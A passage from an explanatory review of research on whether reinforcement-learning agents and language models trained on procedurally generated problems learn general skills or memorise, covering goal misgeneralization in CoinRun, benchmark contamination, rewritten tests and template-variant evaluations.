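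Adding training levels may first lower and then raise agents' scores on those levels. In a harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over platforms, agents scored 14.0 on their training levels when they had 100 of them, 10.4 when they had 1,600, and 16.0 when the supply was unlimited. Their scores on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 8.9 to 15.9. Memorising apparently became less effective as the number of levels grew, and the agents needed more than 1,600 before general skill fully made up for the loss.

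*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to Procgen, a collection of 16 generated games. Agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and moved on only after completing each one. They became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Researchers still use Procgen in much the same way. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, trains agents on the first 200 easy levels of each game and tests them on later ones.

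### The coin that never moved

The coin in CoinRun was always at the far right, so an agent could get the full reward by running right and ignoring the coin. These results therefore don't show whether training on enough levels teaches an agent to seek the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels, far more than the agents in the original study had needed, and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully in new levels, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to aim for the end, where the generator had always put the coin during training.

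An agent can pick up a moved coin by accident if the coin is in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it died or got stuck less often. Without the baseline, readers might have taken the 59% as evidence that the agent partly understood the goal.

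No number of extra levels from the original generator would have revealed the problem, because running right works on all of them.

When Langosco and colleagues changed the generator to place the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it, and randomising it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

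Agents trained in mazes needed more variation. Those that had always found a piece of cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged it. The agents improved, but they kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer reliable in training.

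### Making the cue fail often enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is in the corner in all but a share α of the training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner gets an average reward within α of the best possible, or within 0.01 if 1% of levels are exceptions. Training never finds the perfect agent, so suppose it stops when the average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop with an agent that ignores the cheese.

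The theorem shows only that such an agent can result, and Langosco's agents improved greatly with exceptions in 2% of levels. But it explains how a model can learn the wrong rule even when the generator includes every kind of problem. The same thing happened with SimpleLogic, where either way of drawing problems could produce any problem in the space, but problems that contradicted the cues were too rare to correct the model.

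Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using a second program to search for training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the agent always runs to the corner, the program supplies levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent stops. They prove that an agent within ε of the best achievable worst case is also within ε of the best result on any mix of levels the generator can produce. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than drawing levels at random, though agents sometimes still learned the wrong goal.

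The guarantee covers only levels that the generator can produce, and the program needs a correct reward for each of them. If a test-maker always gives the numbers in the order the solution uses them, as in the pencil example, the generator cannot produce a problem that breaks this pattern, however carefully its instances are chosen. Someone has to notice the pattern and change the templates, or test the model on problems written by somebody else.

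## Language models given further training on a generator's problems

The iGSM models were trained only on problems from one generator. A released language model can already read English, do arithmetic and write programs before anyone trains it on a generator's output. This further training, called fine-tuning, can change the model's scores a great deal with only a few hundred problems. By testing the model before and after, researchers can measure whether it improves on new instances of the same templates, harder instances, other templates, or benchmarks that other people made.

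### Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, every person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ava says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". Ben can't be a knight, because then Ava would be one too, and her statement that he is a knave would be true. So Ben is a knave, and Ava is a knight. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", then Ben is a knight and Ava is a knave.

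Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, built a generator that produces such puzzles and can change a statement in one and work out the new answer. With eight people there are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini separately for each number of people from three to eight, using 1,000 puzzles each time. For two people they used only 200, because there are few different puzzles of that size.

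They then calculated a memorisation score, the share of all puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not after a small change. If a model solves 90 of its 100 training puzzles and still solves 50 of those after the change, the score is 0.4. For eight-person training puzzles, scores were around 0.5.

The score also reflects ordinary unreliability. A model with a 70% chance of solving any puzzle, old or new, would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 without having memorised anything. The generally higher scores on training puzzles than on test puzzles are better evidence of memorisation. Accuracy also fell more when a statement was changed than when the puzzle was reworded. This fits with memorisation, because the generator ensures that the changed puzzle has a different answer, so a recalled answer is always wrong. Accuracy fell to almost zero when the puzzle said that knights lie and knaves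 tell the truth, but that may have more to do with the usual meaning of "knight" than with memory of particular puzzles.

The same models also got better at puzzles they could not have memorised. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved results on other sizes. When Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning, its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from almost zero to 52%. Random guessing would solve 1 in 256. Training on 10,000 puzzles also brought accuracy on new four- and five-person puzzles to about 90%. The gains did not always extend to easier puzzles. A model trained on written-out reasoning for eight-person puzzles sometimes got stuck on two-person puzzles, listing assumptions and contradictions without reaching a conclusion.

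In another experiment, Llama3-8B improved even though every training answer gave at least one person the wrong role. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that were right. However, their method makes 60% of the roles wrong in an average five-person answer, so the model may have learned something simpler, such as how to set out an answer. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all its five-person training answers contained errors.

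As training continued, Llama3-8B solved more of the training puzzles, which raised its memorisation score. But a shrinking share of the puzzles it solved were ones it could solve only in their exact original form. Memorisation and skill therefore grew together, so evidence of one does not rule out the other. As with iGSM, all the tests came from one generator, so they do not show whether the models got better at logic in general.

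### Rewriting a test that has leaked

Test-makers may rewrite a benchmark so that it can still be used on models that have trained on it. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried 20 ways of doing this on models they had deliberately contaminated. They checked ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters for signs of earlier exposure to five benchmarks, then fine-tuned each model on each benchmark. The mild version of this training was one pass through the test items mixed with 20,000 other examples, and the intensive version was three passes through the test items alone.

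They judged each method by two measures:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting.
- Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination. If a contaminated model newly gets 10 out of 100 rewritten questions right and 2 wrong, resistance is 0.88.

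The table gives average results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after mild contamination:

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.927 | 0.883 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Six kinds of rewriting combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New question in a similar style | 0.696 | 0.912 |
| New question that asks for analysis of the same topic | 0.666 | 0.970 |

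Light rewording barely helped. No method that kept the questions' meaning was significantly better than leaving the test unchanged on all five benchmarks. Writing new questions worked much better, but a test with low fidelity to the original may measure something else. One method changed "At what age can you vote?" to ask about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

The effect of rewriting also depended on the benchmark. RepliQA asks about fictional people and events, so remembering the training answers was probably the main way a contaminated model could do better. Translating its questions into Chinese raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, however, rewriting made little difference. Resistance was 0.748 for the unchanged problems and between 0.739 and 0.768 for every kind of rewriting. Fine-tuning on more than a thousand such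 problems may change how a model approaches all of them, however they are worded. Any such change counts as contamination under the resistance measure, whether the model has learned something useful or just makes different mistakes.

This may also explain why rewording worked so much better against the small models of Schaeffer and colleagues, which could only recall.

None of the 20 methods replaces the numbers in a problem and recomputes the answer, as the pencil template does. The closest method is to write a new question in a similar style. Sun and colleagues tested it only on MMLU and a school science test, and a language model supplied the answers. Their results are strong evidence against relying on paraphrases, but provide little evidence about templates with changing numbers.

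### Training on half of a benchmark

A training text can be equivalent to a test item without sharing its wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training text a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the problem in the text is enough to solve the test item. By this definition, the question about Omar's marbles is a semantic duplicate of the one about Maya's pencils.

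They looked for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. They searched 1% of the text from its main training and all of it from the later stages. Every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did about 76% of a set of problems from the competitive programming site CodeForces. None of the standard filters for removing test items caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

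To measure the effect on scores, they split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on one half (the "seen" items), using either exact copies or semantic duplicates. They then tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the worked solutions for training.

The benchmarks differ in how much their items have in common:

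- MuSR's items in this experiment are murder mysteries with two suspects. Its generator builds a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity, and a language model turns the tree into a long story. Both halves therefore come from the same generator.
- ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses numbered clues to work out, for example, who owns which pet. The puzzles vary in size but have the same form.
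- People wrote MBPP's exercises one at a time, so they have less in common.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The semantic duplicates are new stories from the same trees for MuSR, paraphrases for ZebraLogic, and reworded tasks with alternative programs for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Before training | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen half | Semantic duplicates: unseen half |
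|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, even when the model had trained on exact copies, so recalling individual stories contributed almost nothing. The 125 training stories were enough for the model to learn something that applied to all the stories, perhaps which kinds of evidence decide a case and which mislead.

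Training on exact copies of MBPP tasks had a very different effect, raising scores by 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the other. A generator may make its items more alike than separate human-written tasks, which would explain the difference between the two benchmarks, although they also differ in many other ways. Semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks raised scores by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the other. Gains of this size are uncertain because each half has only about 210 tasks and each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

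The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret. Training on exact copies raised scores by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, while training on paraphrases made little difference. Combining paraphrases with new categories and reordered clues lowered scores by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's published training data already contained exact copies of about half the puzzles, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model. The developers have since corrected the error.

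Training on texts that resembled the test items but were not duplicates did not raise the model's scores. After training on the texts most similar to MuSR by an automatic measure, the model scored between 65.3% and 68.6%, about the same as before. On ZebraLogic, similar texts lowered the score to 22.9%. This makes it unlikely that practice with the same topics explains the gains. However, the paper describes Opus's worked solutions only for the duplicates, and the similar texts may have been worse teaching material.

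The choice of teacher clearly affected the score. In a shorter training run on exact copies, Olmo 3 reached 87.1% on MuSR with solutions by Opus, which itself scores 91.6%, and 82.5% with solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%. Both results are close to the teacher's own score, so part of what Olmo 3 learned may be a stronger model's way of working through a long story, which is not specific to MuSR's generator.

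Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to a benchmark's untrained items but not to related benchmarks. For MuSR, the related benchmark was True Detective, another set of mysteries. The score stayed at about 28%, but random guessing would get 24%, so the test was probably too hard to show a modest improvement. For ZebraLogic they used school science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems did improve results on a related benchmark, raising the score on HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming tasks, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The experiment gives good evidence that gains extend to untrained items in the same benchmark, but much weaker evidence that they don't extend to related benchmarks.

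Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP task, and applied this rate to MuSR. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

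The rate of 4 in 10,000 applied to each of the 125 seen mysteries, so MuSR stories made up 5% of the training examples, although the search had found none in Olmo 3's actual data. The experiment is a reasonable imitation of a developer training on a generator's output, but a less convincing imitation of accidental contamination by text from the internet.

### Harder problems and new combinations

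Mysteries from one generator are all of roughly the same kind. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how well training transfers to problems that differ from the training set in a controlled way. They wrote 40 generators of mathematics problems with adjustable difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time, with a reward for correct answers.

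In the first experiment, the model was trained on difficulty levels 1 and 2 and tested on levels 1 to 3. Accuracy on logic-grid puzzles started at about 30% and rose by 61 percentage points on levels 1 and 2 and by 53 on level 3. In geometry, it rose by 31 points on levels 1 and 2 but only 8 on level 3.

Training on more levels did not always improve accuracy at the next level. For problems about the greatest common divisor of two numbers, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3%.

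The second experiment tested the model on combinations of two skills it had practised separately. For example, the model trained on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and on finding the roots of a polynomial, then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Its accuracy on this combination did not improve. In most of the other cases, accuracy on the separate skills rose, in one case by nearly 70 points, but accuracy on the combination rose by about 6 points or less.

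In the third experiment, the familiar method no longer worked well. The model practised solving equations such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0 by trying likely fractions and factoring. One of the test equations was:

> x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

No fraction solves this equation, but substituting x = t − 2/t cancels most of the terms and leaves t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic equation in t⁵ whose solutions are 8 and −4, and both give x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196. On most test sets of this kind, accuracy stayed close to zero after training. The largest gain was 10 points, and the model's solutions showed that it was still using the old method, which happened to work on some of the simpler items. For problems about the rank of a matrix, training improved accuracy by 56 points on the familiar kind but lowered it by 30 points on the kind that needed a new approach.

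Largely the same group found more transfer in DELTA, a later benchmark of programming problems (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025, *RL Grokking Recipe*). In the main transfer experiment, the model writes a program that simulates balls bouncing inside a polygon and gives their exact positions at a given time. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from each of six families, such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. The share of training problems it solved stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% at around step 200.

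The trained model solved 70 to 85% of new problems at the training difficulty, depending on the family. It solved 50 to 75% at the next level, 15 to 50% at the one after, and under 10% at the hardest. On unseen combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, its score rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70%. But scores stayed near zero for unusual motion, such as a ball that bounces straight up and down forever, although a correct simulation would in principle handle this too.

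DELTA attributes the difference from OMEGA to the way programs fit together. A programmer can often combine code that rotates a container with code that applies gravity, but someone who can find common divisors and factor polynomials still has to see how one skill applies to the other. This is plausible, but no experiment changed only the way the skills combine. The two experiments used different base models, and the DELTA model trained on six times as many problems, from six related families at once.

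Both studies found very little transfer to problems that needed a new method. They used models with 4 and 7 billion parameters and relatively short training, so their results do not establish a limit on such transfer for language models in general.

### Templates withheld from training

A more direct test of template memorisation is to train on some of a generator's templates and withhold others. Sun and colleagues did this on a small scale with Manufactoria, a puzzle game for which they invented a programming language. The solver writes a program that accepts or rejects strips of coloured tape. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct could not solve any problems from one family, in which a strip must contain a particular sequence of colours, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers first rewarded the model for each test its programs passed, then only for programs that passed every test.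 The model eventually solved every new problem from that family.

They then replaced the first stage with practice on other families. The model learned the target family almost perfectly after basic exercises and a family about other colour patterns, but it made little progress after the same exercises and an equally difficult family that treated the colours as digits of a number. Both cases used the same programming language, so the practice problems had to require a similar solution as well as make the model familiar with the generator's format.

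In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) used templates for procedures that an AI agent must carry out with simple arithmetic tools. In one template, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and passes the results to a further tool. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 300 examples of 15 templates, rewarding it both for following the procedure and for getting the right answer.

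| Test | Instances | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained templates with new values | 83 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| Trained templates with new tool names | 39 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Two withheld templates | 39 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Full benchmark, with longer procedures | 360 | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Part of the full benchmark with no counterpart in training | about 30 | 13.3% | 46.7% |

The gain was 38.5 points on withheld templates and 62.7 points on trained templates with new values. Memory of complete templates cannot explain the gain on withheld templates. Elkoussy and Perez regard the last row as their strongest evidence that the model learned procedures in general.

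That evidence is limited. The full benchmark has 12 templates with 30 instances each, and the published group averages fit the overall average only if the last group has about 30 instances, or one template. If instances of a template were as correlated as in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (r of about 0.4), 30 of them would give no more information than 2.5 independent questions, and the 39 instances of the two withheld templates no more than five. The training set also contained other templates with branching and several stages, so the withheld ones were not entirely new.

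Some of the gain on the full benchmark may also come from learning when to stop. The untrained model used an average of about 50 tool calls per problem, often without making progress, and the trained one used about 9. Knowing when to stop would help with many procedures, but it cannot explain the gain on the two withheld templates, where the number of calls hardly changed.

A larger set of withheld tasks comes from Reasoning Gym, the collection of more than 100 generators. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 13 of its tasks and tested it on those and on ten others. From four solved examples of a task, the model writes a small program (a "tool") that should solve any instance, and then uses it on new questions. The table shows average accuracy for the same base model with different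 kinds of training:

| Version of the model | 13 trained tasks | 10 withheld tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning in words | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Untrained, writing tools | 77.6% | 58.3% |
| Trained to imitate a larger model's solutions | 92.2% | 63.2% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to write and use tools | 85.2% | 79.9% |

The imitation-trained model scored 7 points higher on the trained tasks but almost 17 points lower on the withheld ones, so the first column alone does not show which model generalises better. This model did not write reusable tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imitation. But another imitation-trained model, which did write tools, reached only 65.8% on the withheld tasks. The training method can therefore greatly affect how well gains transfer to other tasks, even with the same generator.

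A tool is in effect a solution template that the model writes for itself. The high score on withheld tasks shows that the model became better at writing such templates from a few examples, which is a more general skill than remembering any one template. It does not show that the model could have solved the tasks without the four examples. Training also helped on GQA, a test of questions about pictures that is not part of Reasoning Gym, although none of the training problems involved pictures. The trained model scored 42.6%, 7.6 points more than the best untrained method with the same base model.

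### Benchmarks from other sources

*Reasoning Core* includes a broader comparison of what generated problems do for unrelated tests. Sileo and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model further training on ordinary text and instructions. In some runs they replaced 20% of this material with problems from one of four generated collections, keeping the total amount of training the same. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds. The table shows the results for the two largest collections:

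| Test | No generated problems | With Reasoning Core | With Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 33.1 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 46.8 | 47.8 | 46.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50.7 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| BBH (algorithmic tasks only) | 43.6 | 45.3 | 40.7 |
| MMLU (without mathematics, logic or computing) | 42.9 | 43.6 | 44.2 |

Only the gains on DROP are large, and the remaining two collections did not improve it. The other changes are below 2 points, except for a 2.9-point fall on algorithmic tasks after training on Reasoning Gym. The experiment does not separate trained generators from withheld ones, so we cannot tell how much larger the gains were on the generators' own problems. But the results on problems from outside the generators are modest compared with the gains of 20 to 60 points that other studies found on new problems from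 the training generator.

Training on a wider range of tasks seemed to help. Sileo and colleagues tried using only 50 Reasoning Gym tasks, chosen because each had improved scores on a set of development problems. This raised the LogiQA score but lowered most of the others compared with using the full collection.

They also found that, for their parsing and route-finding problems, training on short final answers transferred better than training on correct step-by-step solutions. For iGSM, training on step-by-step solutions gave higher scores than training on final answers, but on the generator's own long problems. Training on step-by-step solutions may teach a model to carry out one procedure without helping much with other tasks.

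Errors in a generator can also limit what a model learns from it. Sileo and colleagues checked 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and confirmed serious defects in 13, including one whose scoring program gave full marks to any non-blank answer. Reinforcement learning on such a task would reward wrong answers as much as right ones. Sileo and colleagues also compared the two collections under reinforcement learning, but they did only one run with each, and the Reasoning Gym run seems to have been unstable. The final scores are therefore weak evidence of which collection transfers better.

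### How far the gains reached

The table compares what each study trained its models on with the most distant problems on which it looked for gains.

| Study | Training problems | How far the gains reached |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 1,000 to 10,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles | New puzzles, including those with more or fewer people |
| Sun and colleagues (rewritten tests) | Five complete benchmarks | Most reworded versions; much less to new questions on the same topics |
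| Spiesberger and colleagues | Half of MuSR, ZebraLogic or MBPP | Unseen half of MuSR (about 20 points); less clear for the others; HumanEval after training on MBPP duplicates (12 points) |
| Sun and colleagues (OMEGA) | 1,000 mathematics problems per experiment | Somewhat harder problems; few combined skills; almost no problems needing a new method |
| Sun and colleagues (DELTA) | 6,000 bouncing-ball problems | Harder problems and new combinations; almost no unusual kinds of motion |
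| Elkoussy and Perez | 300 examples of 15 templates | Two withheld templates (38.5 points), with the same kind of tools |
| Tam and colleagues | 13 Reasoning Gym tasks | Ten withheld tasks (about 22 points over untrained tool-writing); questions about pictures (7.6 points) |
| Sileo and colleagues | Mixed text with 20% generated problems | DROP (6 to 9 points with the two largest collections); small or no gains on other outside tests |

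## Released models tested on original problems and on variants

Outsiders can test a company's finished model, but they cannot train it twice, once with a benchmark in its training data and once without. They usually test it on the original problems, whose answers may have been in its training data, and then on variants, whose answers probably weren't. If the model scores lower on the variants, the difference may show how many of the original answers it had memorised.

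But the score can also fall because the variants are harder, because some of them are faulty, or by chance. Published gaps range from less than 1 percentage point to almost 50, and much of this range comes from how researchers made the variants.

### The first comparisons

Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues (not the team behind BeyondBench) applied the method to MATH in 2024, changing the numbers in its competition problems so that the answers changed too. Models scored markedly lower on the new versions. GSM-Symbolic did the same later that year with GSM8K, whose problems are easier.

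Other researchers have since repeated the GSM-Symbolic comparison with other models. Mondorf and colleagues drew instances at random and found that accuracy fell by 9.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and by 2.2% for Qwen-2.5-72B, both from 2024. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in *GSM-SEM*, most of them from 2025, and ran two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on average, close to the 3 points that Enevoldsen and colleagues measured with open-weight models. The falls ranged from 0.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 5.2 points for GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort. GPT-5.1 lost only 2.2 points with minimal effort, so more reasoning did not reliably shrink the gap.

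### Models that can finish a problem by themselves

A gap is easier to interpret with separate evidence that the model saw the original problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence by giving models only the first part of each problem. One problem from MATH asks for how many whole numbers n above 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the words before 2²⁴, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and correctly answered 7. Meta's Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question.

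The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Problems | Number | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (a sample of MATH) | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (American school contest) | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (a harder contest) | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

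Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out in 2024, before the last two sets existed. It correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, although the missing text often contained information needed to solve them. It correctly answered 2.0% of the truncated LiveMathBench problems. These results are hard to explain without contamination.

The contamination matters for a claim about reinforcement learning. Several research groups had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when they were rewarded at random or for wrong answers. Wu and colleagues reproduced the improvement with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the same training did little for Llama or made it worse. Part of Qwen's gain came only from adjusting to the test's format. It did badly at first because the researchers presented the questions in a chat format it had not learned, and it did much better without this format even before the training.

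Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, so that none of them could have been in Qwen's training data. On these problems, training with correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. A researcher who had used only MATH-500 could have concluded that it hardly matters which answers are rewarded, which is false for the generated problems.

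Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to contamination and reject the explanation that Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit from any training. Their view is plausible, but the two tests differ in more than familiarity. MATH-500 contains competition problems in words, while the generated test contains bare calculations with decimal answers. Variants of the MATH-500 problems would have isolated the effect of familiarity better.

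### Solving one variant or all of them

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, made variants of contest problems that many researchers use to test reinforcement-trained models. They started with 40 problems from AMC 2023 and 30 each from AIME 2024 and 2025. They turned 86 of the 100 into templates and generated up to five instances from each. The other 14 apparently stayed in the tests unchanged.

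Yao and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The loose score is the average share of variants that a model solves. The strict score counts a problem only if the model solves every variant of it. They recommend the strict score and use it for their headline results. The table shows the average fall in score for six 7-billion-parameter models, as a percentage of each model's original score. The strict column contains the published averages, and the loose column is the same calculation with the loose scores.

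| Test | Average fall, strict score | Average fall, loose score |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 48% | 15% |
| AIME 2024 | 59% | 16% |
| AIME 2025 | 73% | 14% |

Most of the headline fall therefore comes from the scoring rule. A model with an 80% chance of solving any version of a problem, including the original, has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of solving all five versions. Its strict score would be far below its original score even if it had memorised nothing. A fair comparison would also require the model to solve the original five times in a row.

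The strict score is still a useful measure of consistency. Light-R1-7B-DS solved 75.8% of the AMC variants. If its successes had been spread randomly across the variants, it would have solved all five variants of about 25% of the problems. It did so for 54.9%, so its successes were concentrated on certain problems. On the remaining problems, it solved a little under half the variants on average.

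Yao and colleagues conclude that some reinforcement-trained models rely on superficial patterns. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only one of the six models without this training, lost the most on AMC. Its loose score was 38.5% below its original score, while the five reinforcement-trained models lost between 2.6% and 17.0%. Its larger loss fits well with its ability to complete AMC problems from their openings. Reinforcement training may have reduced the other models' dependence on remembered answers, or may have made them better at solving problems they did not remember.

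The AIME 2025 results show that percentage falls can mislead when scores are low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also lost 34.2% of its score there, although it cannot have seen these problems in its original training. But its score fell only from 4.8 to 3.2 points, and the original score varied by about 3 points between repeated runs, so the fall could easily be chance.

The rules for choosing a variant's numbers can also hide memorisation. One AMC problem is to find the acute angle between lines with slopes 2 and 1/3, which is 45 degrees. The VAR-MATH template varies one slope and calculates the other to keep the angle at 45 degrees, so a model that has memorised only the answer "45" gets every variant right.

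### Neat numbers and awkward ones

Drawing numbers at random usually loses the neat values that people choose when they write mathematics problems. One original problem in RV-Bench, the benchmark Hong, Wu and colleagues present in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, has a right triangle whose two shorter sides are 10 and 24, so the longest side is exactly 26 and the answer is 10/26. The published template draws both shorter sides at random from the whole numbers from 5 to 30. Only 24 of the 676 possible pairs give a whole number for the longest side, so almost every variant needs an awkward square root.

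Hong and colleagues write that they controlled the difficulty by hand and that calculation errors did not increase significantly on the variants, so harder arithmetic is less likely to be the main cause of the gap. The variants could still be harder in other ways, for example if a shortcut works for the original numbers but not for the new ones.

RV-Bench uses 115 problems from MATH and 115 from LeetCode, a website with programming exercises. Hong and colleagues reworded the LeetCode problems as mathematics questions. They drew five instances of each problem and tested 33 models, the newest from early 2025. In both sets, every model did worse on the variants than on the originals. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, fell from 97.4% to 92.5% on MATH and from 82.6% to 77.6% on LeetCode.

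Averaged over all 33 models, the published scores fall from the originals to the variants by 9.9 points for MATH and 9.8 for LeetCode. MATH and its solutions are widely available online, while the LeetCode questions were new in this form. If remembered answers caused most of the gap, it should be larger for MATH. LeetCode's website publishes worked examples, so some of those answers may also have been familiar. But the nearly equal falls suggest that much of the gap has a cause common to both halves, such as variants that are slightly harder than the originals.

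Weaker models' scores fell more on MATH. The correlation between a model's score on the variants and the size of the fall was −0.72. This could mean that weaker models rely more on memory, or that they are more sensitive to a small increase in difficulty. On LeetCode, the correlation was only −0.14.

### Faulty variants

Hong and colleagues also counted the templates for which a model solved the original but at most one of the five variants. For o3-mini, there were 7 such templates among the 115 from MATH. It failed at least 28 of their 35 variants, which is 4.9% of all the MATH variants. Its accuracy was 4.9 points lower on the variants than on the originals, so these 7 templates could account for the entire gap.

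DeepSeek-R1 also had 7 such templates, although it solved all 115 originals. Most of the other top models had between 5 and 10. A model might fail like this because it remembers the original answer and can't solve the problem, but an error in the answer formula or a missing constraint would have the same effect. If memorisation is the cause, the failed templates should differ between models, since the models had different training data, whereas every strong model should fail a faulty template. A list of the templates each model failed would therefore be more informative than the average score.

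Errors are also possible when a language model writes the variants. Singh and colleagues had language models invent new stories for GSM8K problems while keeping the numbers, the calculation and the answer. In one variant, Arjun takes $1,100 to a shop and spends all but $11 on crackers at $0.25 and pretzels at $1. He buys 4 crackers, so the answer is 1,088 pretzels. In another, Priya spent $1,100 on fruit baskets and vegetable baskets at the same prices and ended up with 1% of her money as change. The intended answer is still 1,088, but if Priya spent $1,100 and bought 4 baskets at $0.25 each, she bought 1,099 of the other kind. Singh and colleagues present this version as an example of wording that is often harder for models, but some of the answers marked wrong may be sensible readings of a badly written question.

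This happened even though two people had checked every variant in the benchmark, and fewer than 3% had failed the check. Original problems can also have faults. One GSM8K problem about Watson's earnings in April doesn't specify how many weeks to count, and models did better on a variant that specified four.

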